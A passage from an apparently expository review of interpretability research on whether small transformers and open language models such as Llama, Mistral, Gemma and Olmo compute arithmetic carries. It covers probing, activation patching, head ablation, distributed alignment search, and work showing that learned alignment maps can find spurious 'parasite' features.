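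In a test on column 4, the researchers replaced activations in every layer. Inserting the average activation of all problems with the source carry produced the predicted digit in about 10% of cases, which is the rate expected from guessing. Inserting activations from individually matched problems produced it in 85–95% of cases. The average mixes problems with different column sums, so it does not determine a particular digit. Because the test included the last layer, it shows that matching is needed but does not locate the carry.

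A further test varied the size of the change. If the source carry is smaller than the target carry by Δ, the new digit should be

(old digit − Δ) mod 10

For column 3, this held in 95–100% of cases for every difference tested. A difference of 10 is not a useful test, because the digit should stay the same. This test is slightly looser than the first because it starts from the digit the network gave before the patch, which may be wrong.

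In columns 4 to 6, the same test moved the digit as predicted in only some cases. Patching the space before column 4's digit had no effect through the fourth layer. Patching the space before column 5's digit after the third and fourth layers had an effect in 36–39% of cases. The network writes column 5's digit before column 4's, and also needs the carry into column 4 to calculate it. After the fifth layer, patching column 4's own space had an effect in 15% of cases. Satariyan and colleagues conclude that the network assembles the carry at the neighbouring position and then passes it on. The order of the effects fits that conclusion, but most cases remain unexplained, and the researchers have not identified the heads that move the carry.

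Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that swaps between matched problems cannot separate the carry from the column total. A source with a column sum of 153 and a carry of 5 would separate them. The target above would then end in 6 if the network took the carry from the source (151 + 5 = 156), or in 8 if it took the total (153 + 5 = 158). Until someone runs this test, the ring remains the better evidence for a separate carry, and the network may use the same quantity that Bai and colleagues looked for.

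Most of the remaining errors were in columns 3 and 4, and almost all were off by exactly one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. So would a small error in the digit itself, because the network represents the digits in order around a circle.

### Does the difficulty come from writing numbers in a line?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that researchers have misdiagnosed the long-range dependency in multiplication. Wei attributes it to their writing both numbers in one line and requiring a transformer to produce the answer in a fixed number of layers. In long multiplication on paper, by contrast, each step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei calls a dependency a *mirage* if another combination of layout and architecture removes it, needs a simpler rule and works on longer inputs.

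Wei demonstrates this with binary numbers. The network receives a grid that already contains the product of every pair of binary digits. At each step, products move diagonally towards the left edge, where each cell stands for one binary place. A cell on the edge keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the left edge develops as follows, with the units first:

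| Step | Left edge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

After the first step, the edge contains the column sums 1, 2 and 1. The next two steps resolve the carries and leave 1001, which is binary for 9.

A network with 321 parameters learned this rule. It repeatedly applies the same operation to every 3 × 3 neighbourhood of cells. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length. All ten training runs succeeded.

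This shows that how far information must travel in one step depends on the layout and the architecture. The answer still depends on distant digits, and a carry still has to cross the whole number, but here it moves one place at a time. Wei accepts this and does not count such gradual movement as long-range dependency.

Wei's experiment is less informative about why transformers fail, because its grid supplies every product from the start, whereas Bai and colleagues' network had to find the right pairs of digits and combine them. Wei's network also trained on intermediate grids, with the correct next grid as the target, so it received far more labelled intermediate quantities than the network with the extra loss. Its success is consistent with the idea that such labels make multiplication learnable.

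Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including three transformers, and none could multiply longer numbers. I put little weight on this comparison because, according to the paper, all five predicted single steps perfectly, which two of them could not have done as described. One processes each cell separately, although a cell's next value depends on its neighbours. The other, a transformer without position information, cannot tell which cells are neighbours.

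*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) shows that a local network can also start from a line of digits. The network repeatedly applies the same local operation, with more steps for longer inputs. It received two binary numbers one after the other and learned only from the answers. The best versions trained on up to 20 bits and made no errors in tests up to 2,000 bits, although only a few of 729 training runs usually generalised that far. Repeating a local operation may therefore matter more for long numbers than arranging the digits in a grid.

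In a follow-up study of this architecture, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found that a network with under 1% errors on random 100-digit decimal products failed much more often when a carry had to pass through many columns. Random tests can therefore miss this weakness. They also found that writing the two numbers one above the other helped with addition but made multiplication harder.

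Wei tested only random pairs, at most 200 for each length. But Wei's network rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, so small errors cannot build up along a carry. Under the correct rule, no cell exceeds 3, so there are only finitely many possible neighbourhoods. Checking all of them would show whether the network is correct for numbers of any length.

A transformer can learn to multiply numbers of a fixed length when the digits are written in a single line. Shen and colleagues' network multiplied 12-digit numbers in this format, and Satariyan and colleagues' networks improved from 1% to 89% without changing it. Wei agrees that transformers can learn multiplication at a fixed length and is mainly concerned with longer numbers. The mirage argument therefore does not explain why Bai and colleagues' ordinary network failed on numbers as long as those in its training data.

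A better layout also does not make multiplication as easy as addition. *The area-time complexity of binary multiplication* proves that, on a computer chip, the combined area and time needed grows faster with the length of the numbers for multiplication than for addition. Similarly, Wei's method multiplies two n-bit numbers by updating a grid of 2n² cells for about n steps, while a local network could add them with a single row of about n cells.

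## Do large language models compute carries?

Small networks learned to compute carries because researchers trained them almost entirely on addition. A large language model learns addition from general text, so it may have learned the written method or another method that gets most short sums right. Researchers have looked for carries in open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters that answer without a calculator or other tools. We can't infer from these results how the strongest current systems add.

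### Carries become decodable as the numbers arrive

The probes in *Addition in Four Movements* found carries in Llama 3 8B Instruct with almost perfect accuracy. The problems were three-digit additions, and each column had its own dataset with equal numbers of problems with and without a carry, so guessing would score 50%. At the last token of the prompt, different quantities became decodable at different depths in the 32-layer model:

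| Quantity | Where it becomes decodable |
|---|---|
| Form of the problem (a + b, b + a or a + a) | Near 100% by layer 14 |
| Carries | Rise from layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, among ten neighbours such as 500–509 | Rises sharply at layer 16, near 100% by layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High and stable after layer 28 |

The model's output developed at similar layers. When intermediate activations were converted directly into next-token scores, the correct answer first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31.

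The model appears to work out the carries and the sum before the digits, but the datasets may explain part of this order. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their units digit, so the probe for "the sum" was a probe for the units digit with the other two digits fixed. The units digit of sums in general was fully decodable only several layers later.

The timing of the carries may also have a simpler explanation. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that information about the two numbers reaches the last token of Llama 3 8B at around layer 15, which is about where the carry probes began to improve. A linear probe can compute a carry from well-stored digits, so the probes may have improved because the digits became available. *Addition in Four Movements* includes no intervention that could distinguish the two explanations.

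### Heads that fetch the next column

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, have stronger evidence because they intervened on the models they studied, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. These models read and write numbers one digit per token, starting with the leading digit. In 44 + 28 = 72, the 7 depends on a carry from the units column. Wang and colleagues call this a carry chain of length 1. In 35556 + 24447 = 60003, the leading 6 depends on the units column, four columns away, so the chain has length 4.

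The researchers first looked for attention heads that affect the carry. For each head, they replaced the information it read from one digit in the column where the carry starts. With carry chains of length 1, changing a single head in Mistral raised the probability of the digit that includes the carry by up to 52 percentage points. When the model writes a digit, the most important heads attend to the two input digits one column to the right, and their attention shifts by one column with each digit written.

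Wang and colleagues then blocked the top two heads from attending to those digits. Accuracy on problems with a chain of length 1 fell steeply:

| Model | Normal | Top two heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

About 98% of the altered answers matched column-by-column addition without the carry, such as 62 for 44 + 28. General damage to the model would have produced more varied mistakes.

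These heads probably deliver the digits rather than a finished carry. One version of the replacement test used pairs of problems without carries, such as 46 + 12 and 41 + 17, which both equal 58. Moving the information about the 7 into the first problem combines it with the 6, and 6 + 7 = 13 requires a carry. Wang and colleagues got much the same results with these pairs as with a source problem that contained a carry. Transferring a stored carry of 0 would have changed nothing, so the model seems to combine the digits after the heads fetch them. In plots of Mistral's activations at the "=" sign, problems with and without a carry separate abruptly at layer 17, which contains one of the two most important heads.

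The evidence for longer carry chains is much weaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that different heads handle carries of different lengths, and the top heads do change with the length. But for chains of length 2, the largest effect of any head in Mistral was only 2 percentage points. For chains of length 4, Mistral got 30% of problems with a carry right and 80% of similar-looking problems without one, such as 35556 + 24442. Gemma did better on the problems with a carry, getting 81% of them right and 37% of the others. Averaged over both kinds of problem, Mistral scored 55% and Gemma 59%, only a little better than guessing whether there is a carry.

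The main result is that an intervention raised Mistral's accuracy on 20-digit additions from 3% to 38%. While the model was writing, ordinary code checked the input digits to see whether the next answer digit needed a carry. If it did, the code increased the attention of selected heads to the column where the carry started; if not, it blocked their attention to the next column. The improvement shows that these heads can make the model add a carry when the code has worked out that one is due, but not that Mistral can work this out for itself over long distances. Even with this help, accuracy on 60-digit numbers was only 0.2%, partly because the model often added digits from different columns.

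### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models predict carries by checking only the next column to the right. This rule would get most sums right. In 147 + 255 = 402, however, the tens digits sum to 9, so whether the hundreds column receives a carry depends on the units. A model following the rule would have to guess, and would write 3 instead of 4 half the time.

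Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had trouble with the first digit of the answer when the carry into it depended on the units column, whether or not the units produced a carry. They did well when the tens column alone determined the carry. Probing also suggests that the models made little use of the units at this point. When they were about to write the hundreds digit, a linear probe identified the units digit of the answer in fewer than 24% of cases at every layer. A probe with perfect access to both units digits of the input would get at least 75% right on random digits, so probably little information about the units had reached that position.

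Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of three-digit additions. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. I don't think the match is as close as it seems. The calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, but one in ten pairs of random digits sums to 9. At that frequency, the rule should score 95%. If all of Gemma's errors fell in that tenth of the problems, it got 71–80% of those problems right, compared with 55% for always guessing "no carry". Gemma may therefore use some information from digits further right.

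When more numbers are added, the sum of the next column to the right determines the carry less often. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums are not enough to determine it. The accuracy of all three models tested, including Llama 3 8B, fell sharply as the number of addends grew.

### Correct digits behind wrong answers

If a model never uses the units digits, its activations should contain little information about a carry it has missed. Sun and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B's activations often contain information about the correct answer even when the model gets a sum wrong. They used 800 three-digit additions, half of which the model had answered incorrectly, and focused on the hundreds digit, where most errors occur. In the last layers, probes predicted the correct digit about as accurately as the digit the model was about to write.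 Comparing the two predictions, or training a probe on whether the answer was right, identified errors with over 90% accuracy.

The model may have worked out the right digit but failed to write it, or the probes may instead be detecting problems where errors are likely. Suppose a model looks only one column ahead and guesses whenever the tens digits sum to 9. All its errors then fall in those problems, but only about 5% of its correct answers do. In a dataset that is half errors, a detector that flags every such problem as an error would be right 97% of the time without computing the answer. A probe for the correct digit could exploit the same imbalance by taking the model's own digit and changing it when the tens digits sum to 9. Testing the probes only on those problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, would separate the two explanations.

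The detectors are useful either way. Although they were trained on plain additions, they also identified wrong steps in written solutions to word problems with over 80% accuracy. When Sun and colleagues had the model redo the flagged steps, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and introduced no errors into the right ones.

### Answers assembled from patterns

A model can also find the right digits without computing a carry. For 547 + 285, suppose one part of the network finds that the sum lies between 826 and 835, and another finds that it ends in 2. Only 832 fits both, so the tens digit is correct even though no part of the network has computed the carry from 7 + 5. Researchers at Anthropic have reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits up addition in a similar way.

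In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found many neurons in Llama 3 8B that could take part in such a method. They patched one MLP neuron at a time and measured the effect on the answer. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) was enough for correct answers if the attention heads and earlier layers of the circuit were also kept. This is about 3,200 neurons across the last 16 layers for each of the four operations.

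The researchers then sorted these neurons by pattern:

1. Record how strongly the neuron responds to each pair of input numbers.
2. For patterns that concern the answer, weight each response by how much the neuron's output favours the correct answer.
3. List the problems with the highest values.
4. Compare this list with the problems that fit a candidate pattern, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is between 150 and 180".
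5. Assign the pattern to the neuron if the overlap is greater than 0.6.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the neurons to at least one pattern. For 226 − 68 = 158, a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 makes the model slightly more likely to answer 158, and neurons with other patterns add to this effect. Disabling all the neurons with a given pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. The researchers call this combination of patterns a "bag of heuristics", in contrast to a general algorithm.

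The patterns include ranges, remainders and sequences of digits, but not carries. A neuron that responded whenever the units digits summed to 10 or more would therefore have been given another label or left in the unclassified 9%. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the patterns, and that models with one token per digit might give different results.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons when a problem is posed in other ways. In each of three Llama 3 models, they listed the important neurons separately for symbols, word problems and Python code, and kept those that appeared in all three lists. The overlap was greatest when each list contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Llama 3 8B solved some problems in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from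 the successful run corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction, while copying those of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model does arithmetic in largely the same way in every format. Their test supports a narrower claim, because both runs use the same problem and the copied activations may simply contain its answer. Most of the labels also fit this explanation. For addition in symbols, labels about the answer were more than four times as common as labels about a single input number. The neurons' roles also varied between formats. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had the same set of labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%.

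### Sums on circles

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give a more exact account of how one model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds. When asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February, rather than moving six steps round the 12-month cycle. It did the same with weekdays and hours.

The researchers located the sum with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation to swap between problems. The sum appears at the last token after the MLP in layer 18. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and its accuracy across such swaps was close to its normal accuracy on month questions. When they moved the sum from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or occasionally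 114. Swaps in this direction gave the expected number over 60% of the time. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the swap gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of these errors arose in converting the sum to a month.

Disabling 28 neurons in that MLP, 0.2% of its total, cut accuracy on additions of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the layer only cut it to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group produces a position on a circle, as if the network added angles. On a circle with 100 positions, 47 steps followed by 28 steps lead to 75. The tens digit includes the carry from 7 + 8 without any neuron needing to signal it.

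This account and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 fits both a remainder pattern and a cycle of 10, and a neuron with a long cycle can look like one that responds to a range. But Feucht and colleagues also show how the groups combine into a sum, which makes the method more systematic than a loose collection of rules.

### Changing a digit without its carry

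In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues describe digit-by-digit circuits that are closer to the written method. They looked for MLP neurons whose activation depends mainly on the digits in one column, and found separate groups for units, tens and hundreds. To test a group, they replaced its activations with those from another problem. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

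In three-digit additions without carries, Llama 3 8B changed only the intended digit in 33–69% of cases, depending on the column. The range was 44–54% for Olmo 2 7B and 15–34% for Llama 3 70B. The groups of neurons are large, and together they included about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of Llama 3 8B.

Carries are a harder test. Suppose the target is 342 + 231 = 573 and the source is 128 + 157 = 285. If the units group contained the whole calculation for its column, copying it from the source to the target should transfer both the 5 and the carry, giving 585. If it contained only the finished digit, the answer would be 575. According to Dalton, the swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* failed to adjust carries properly. This could be because these neurons produce digits after the carries have been computed elsewhere, or because the model never computes carries separately.

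### Attempts to switch a carry in Olmo 3

Dalton tried to control the carry itself in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, comparing an early version, after supervised fine-tuning, with the final version, after reinforcement learning. The first step was to find carry information with probes. These are the average scores over all layers for the carry coming into a column, in prompts that ask the model to reason step by step:

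| Position | Always guessing the commoner label | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Two thirds through the written reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Answer digits | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |

The scores at the end of the prompt are well above the baseline, but a probe given only one of the two digits in the previous column could score about 75% on random problems. Probes for the answer digits scored below their baseline of 25%.

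Dalton then intervened in three ways. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in random directions. Dalton trained DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit additions in which swapping the carry should change exactly one answer digit. On 64 new pairs, DAS produced the complete predicted answer for one pair in the early version and eight in the final one. It swapped about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. The third method, activation patching, replaced the layer-27 activations of the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. On another 64 pairs, it never produced the complete predicted answer in either version.

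### Carries written out in words

The carries in the model's written reasoning are easier to manipulate. A typical solution first states that a column produces a carry and then uses it, as in "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". Dalton blocked the model's attention to such statements while it wrote the rest of the solution. Blocking only the statement that uses the carry disrupted the digit in its column about as much as blocking a random statement, perhaps because the one before it contains the same information. Blocking both had a much larger effect on the share of correct answers:

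| Attention blocked to | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Two random statements | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| The two carry statements | 57.1% | 53.6% |

Some of this is general disruption, since the model also got more digits wrong in other columns and more often failed to finish. In the early version, the extra effect on the carry's own column was within the margin of error.

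Wrong reasoning can also make the model fail a problem it would otherwise get right. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly when asked for the result alone, but the early version's written solution ended in a wrong answer. When given that solution to continue from, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven.

The model can do some sums without writing out the carries. On 100 additions with two or four digits, the early version scored 99% and the final version 98% without writing any reasoning. So it must either compute many carries internally or get the digits without them.

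### Why the failed interventions do not rule carries out

Most of the probe scores come from prompts that ask for reasoning first. At the end of such a prompt, the model is about to write the opening of a solution, which doesn't yet depend on the carry. *Addition in Four Movements* probed a model that was about to write the answer, and reported scores near 100%. The gap is not necessarily due to the prompt, because the models and training sets also differ, but carry information might be much clearer in Olmo when the carry affects what it writes next.

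The interventions also left the model with other ways to get the carry. The patch at layer 27, for example, did not change earlier layers, so information about the original digits was still available there to the tokens that followed. Similarly, ablating one head at a time would not have revealed the carry in many of the small addition networks, because several heads often deliver it.

Dalton also suggests that the carry may be spread over many tokens or layers, that it may be stored in a non-linear form, or that the training of DAS may have failed. There may also be no separate carry to swap. If Olmo combines an approximate size with a last digit, no part of its activations will behave like a carry, which would explain why the swaps fail. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

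In 15 pairs of solutions that the model had written itself, patching made the predicted digit somewhat more likely than a control patch did. This held for every combination of versions. Dalton treats the result as exploratory because the sample is small and the main test had failed.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that DAS can find a quantity inside an arithmetic calculation in a model of similar size. But that quantity was the sum, and DAS found it in a different model, just before the model answered. It is not known whether DAS would find a carry there.

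### How both readings could be true

The evidence for carries and for other methods comes mostly from different models and problems. Token format may be the most important difference. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B write one digit at a time, and each digit depends on whether the next column produces a carry. Llama 3 writes any answer up to 999 as a single token, so it can combine size and remainders without working out the digits one at a time. The studies of patterns and circles used only single-token answers. They therefore don't show how Llama 3 handles a sum such as 547285 + 285900, which needs a carry from one three-digit token to the next.

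Operand length matters because a rule that uses only the neighbouring column is enough for most short sums. Wang and colleagues count a carry chain longer than 1 in about 17% of random three-digit additions, 56% of ten-digit additions and 86% of twenty-digit additions. The same model can therefore appear to have learned to carry when tested on short numbers but not when tested on long ones.

Training data can change the method a model uses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on data in which long carry chains, and similar-looking additions without a carry, were common. The model kept its attention heads for the neighbouring column and developed two new kinds. One appears to detect how the digits in each column add up, and the other attends directly to the column where the carry starts, however far away it is. After training on chains of up to ten columns, the model was 99.7% accurate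 on chains of length 4. Disabling the first kind of head reduced this to 55% and disabling the second reduced it to 52%, but neither affected accuracy on chains of length 1. Accuracy fell sharply on chains longer than those in training, so the model still hadn't learned a general procedure.

There is little evidence about the effect of model size. Nikankin and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3 8B and 70B, while the digit swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* worked less often in the larger model. Dalton studied only one size.

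A useful next experiment would be to try Dalton's carry swaps on Mistral 7B with short sums, where blocking two known heads removes the carry without changing the other digits. If the swaps failed there too, their failure in Olmo would be weak evidence about how Olmo handles carries. If they succeeded, it would be more likely that Olmo handles carries differently than Mistral does.

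## Can a learned match between network and algorithm mislead?

In ordinary activation patching, the researcher chooses which activation to replace. Researchers can instead write down an algorithm for addition and let an optimiser search a language model's activations for something that behaves like the algorithm's carry. One such search appeared to find a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers who ran it then showed that the result was probably spurious.

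### Addition as a small graph

*Causal abstraction* is the claim that a network behaves like a stated algorithm when researchers change matching parts of both in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this claim.

For two-digit addition, the algorithm needs only one intermediate variable, the carry c₁. With a₁a₀ and b₁b₀ as the two numbers, its graph is:

- a₀, b₀ → carry: c₁ = 1 if a₀ + b₀ is at least 10, otherwise 0
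- a₀, b₀ → last digit of the answer: (a₀ + b₀) mod 10
- a₁, b₁, c₁ → the rest of the answer: a₁ + b₁ + c₁

A test uses two problems, a *base* that receives the carry and a *source* that supplies it. Take 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source. Since 8 + 1 = 9, the carry is 0.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with its carry forced to 0. The tens give 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the last digit is still 1, so the answer is 81.
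3. Run the network on both problems, and copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the source run to the base run.
4. Let the network finish, and check whether it answers 81.

An answer of 91 would mean the swap had no effect, and an answer of 29 would mean it copied the source's whole answer. The opposite swap should turn 29 into 39. If the network and the algorithm give the same answers after swaps for every possible pair of problems, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

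### How DAS chooses what to swap

A network may spread the carry over thousands of numbers in an activation, so swapping single numbers could miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, first rotates the activation. If h is the activation and R is a rotation, the new coordinates are

z = R h

The researcher decides in advance how many coordinates to swap; call this number k. DAS replaces the first k coordinates of the base's z with the source's, leaves the others unchanged, and rotates the result back. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it only changes which directions count as coordinates.

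DAS learns R by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. For the pair above, it adjusts R to make the network more likely to answer 81 after the swap. It does the same for thousands of other pairs, then measures accuracy on pairs not used in training.

When k = 1, the whole procedure comes down to one direction r of length 1:

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] r

The expression in brackets measures how far apart the two problems are along r, and the swap moves the base that far along r. A rotation therefore has to use the same direction to read the carry and to write it.

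Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a more direct test than a probe of whether a network uses a carry, because it learns a direction in which changing the activations produces the answers that a changed carry would cause. But training can find any direction that produces those answers, including one the network does not use for carrying.

### The carry in a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made this carry one of the standard tests in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They generated sums from all pairs of one- and two-digit numbers in six wordings, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", and kept only problems the model answered correctly. They looked for the carry in every layer at two positions, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt.

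Half of the test pairs were random. The other half required the tens digit of the sum to change and kept much else fixed. For example, one pair had 17 + 75 = 92 as the base and 11 + 71 = 82 as the source.

Besides DAS, Mueller and colleagues tested a method that learns a mask, a list of which coordinates to swap. They applied it to the activation's original coordinates, to its principal components, and to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The simplest method swapped the entire activation. The table gives accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

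| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask on original coordinates | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask on principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| Mask on SAE features | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |
| Entire activation | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |

As a baseline, a swap that does nothing scores about 25%. It gets none of the other pairs right and about half of the random ones, because two random problems have the same carry about half the time. In the example with 17 + 75, the predicted answer, 82, is also the source's own answer. If the same is true of the other pairs of this kind, a swap that copies the whole answer scores about 50%. DAS does better than that in Llama's best layer but still fails on a third of the swaps.

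Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and see only "faint signs of success" in Llama. DAS can do much better on other variables, such as the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, which it found in Llama with 91% accuracy in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no separate carry, or may store it in a form no rotation can isolate.

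The second possibility encouraged researchers to try more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team added a simple non-linear function to DAS. In Llama, this raised the best-layer score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but the carry score stayed at 65%.

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

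A slightly different extension of DAS did much better on the carry. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) rotated Llama's activation as before, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swapped one of the two resulting numbers. This map can stretch a single plane of the activation and leaves everything else unchanged.

They trained on 34,400 pairs of problems and tested on 1,000 others, using the last token of the prompt. A one-dimensional rotation could not reliably reproduce the effect of the carry, but the richer map could, and it worked best at layer 20. A researcher could easily have concluded from this that Llama computes a carry and that rotations are too restrictive to find it.

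Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that the map instead joined two unrelated directions. A *discriminative direction* separates problems with a carry from those without. Moving an activation along a *steering direction* changes the answer predictably. They call the combination a *parasite feature* if the network does not normally use the discriminative direction to control the steering direction.

A made-up network shows how this works. Suppose two numbers in its activation matter here:

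- u is 1 if the problem has a carry and −1 if not, but no later layer reads it.
- v is 0 in every ordinary problem. Pushing it below −3 lowers the answer by 10, and pushing it above 3 raises the answer by 10.

The network does not use u to add. To turn 91 into 81, however, a swap only has to turn the difference in u into a large enough change in v. For a base with a carry and a source without one, u differs by −2:

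| Type of swap | Change in u | Change in v | Answer to 27 + 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, at 45° between u and v | −1 | −1 | 91 |
| Read u, write u and twice as much of v | −2 | −4 | 81 |

No other rotation angle would move v further. A linear map that stretches the plane can amplify the effect by reading along one direction and writing along another. The same map turns 29 into 39 when the source has a carry and leaves the answer unchanged when the two carries agree, so it would score 100%.

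### When a parasite must exist

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind always exists under three assumptions:

1. The activation has a steering direction, with one output beyond a threshold on one side and the other output beyond a threshold on the opposite side.
2. It has a discriminative direction that separates the two groups of inputs with a clear gap.
3. The groups are compact enough, compared with the gap between them and the distance to the steering thresholds, for one amount of amplification to suit every swap.

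The third assumption balances two needs. In the made-up network, let u vary from 0.8 to 1.2 with a carry and from −1.2 to −0.8 without one. With an amplification of 2, a swap between groups moves v by at least 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which crosses the threshold of 3. A swap within a group moves it by at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which does not. If the two directions are at right angles, the amplification λ must satisfy

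(M + T) / D < λ < G / S

Here T is the steering threshold and M is the furthest any ordinary activation lies along the steering direction. D is the guaranteed gap between the groups along the discriminative direction, and S is the largest difference within a group. G is the smallest distance from any activation to a steering threshold. The proof also requires the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, which they nearly always do when Llama adds two-digit numbers.

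None of the theorem's assumptions requires the two directions to be related, so the theorem covers many algorithms that the network does not implement.

A second theorem shows that pure rotations can also find parasites, under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify, so the groups must already lie far enough apart. If u were 4 and −4 in the example, the 45° rotation would move v by −4 and change the answer to 81.

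Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tested real models for an absurd rule, in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. The rule gives "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". Using the richer map, they found this rule in Pythia 1B, a small language model that handles normal agreement well. In GPT-2 Medium, they found it about as well with ordinary rotations as with the richer map. Limiting a study to rotations reduces the risk of a misleading match but does not remove it.

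### Why the carry in Llama looks spurious

The richer map's success does not by itself show whether Llama has a carry, because finding a real carry could also take more than a rotation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer three further pieces of evidence.

They moved activations to many points in the learned plane and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 separated along the perpendicular diagonal. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement, where singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

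The position of the prompts is stronger evidence than the right angle, because stretching a plane changes its angles but does not move points from one region to another. If the plane held a carry that the network was using, problems with a carry and problems without one should have fallen in different output regions, as the singular and plural prompts did.

The researchers then removed the plane from the activation at layer 20. Accuracy on two-digit additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. A model that lost every carry but otherwise added normally would get about 45% of random problems wrong, so the plane was not essential.

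Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that networks can compensate for parts that researchers remove, so a small drop does not prove that the plane was unused. The layer also matters, because Feucht and colleagues located the finished sum in this model at layer 18, though with differently worded prompts. By layer 20, the model may already have used the carry, and the steering direction may only change a completed sum.

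The most telling experiment kept the carry as the input but changed its supposed effect, so that a changed carry had to add or subtract n instead of 10. With n = 3, giving 27 + 64 the carry of 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet the richer map reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every n from 1 to 9.

This removes most of the evidence that the map had found a carry in Llama, because the same procedure also works for nine false algorithms. Llama may still have a carry, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open that the model represents it in a non-linear form. Their result is also a reason to be cautious about DAS results on other models, including Dalton's few successful carry swaps in Olmo 3.

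### With no limit on the map, every algorithm fits

The problem is worse for non-linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs never produce identical activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

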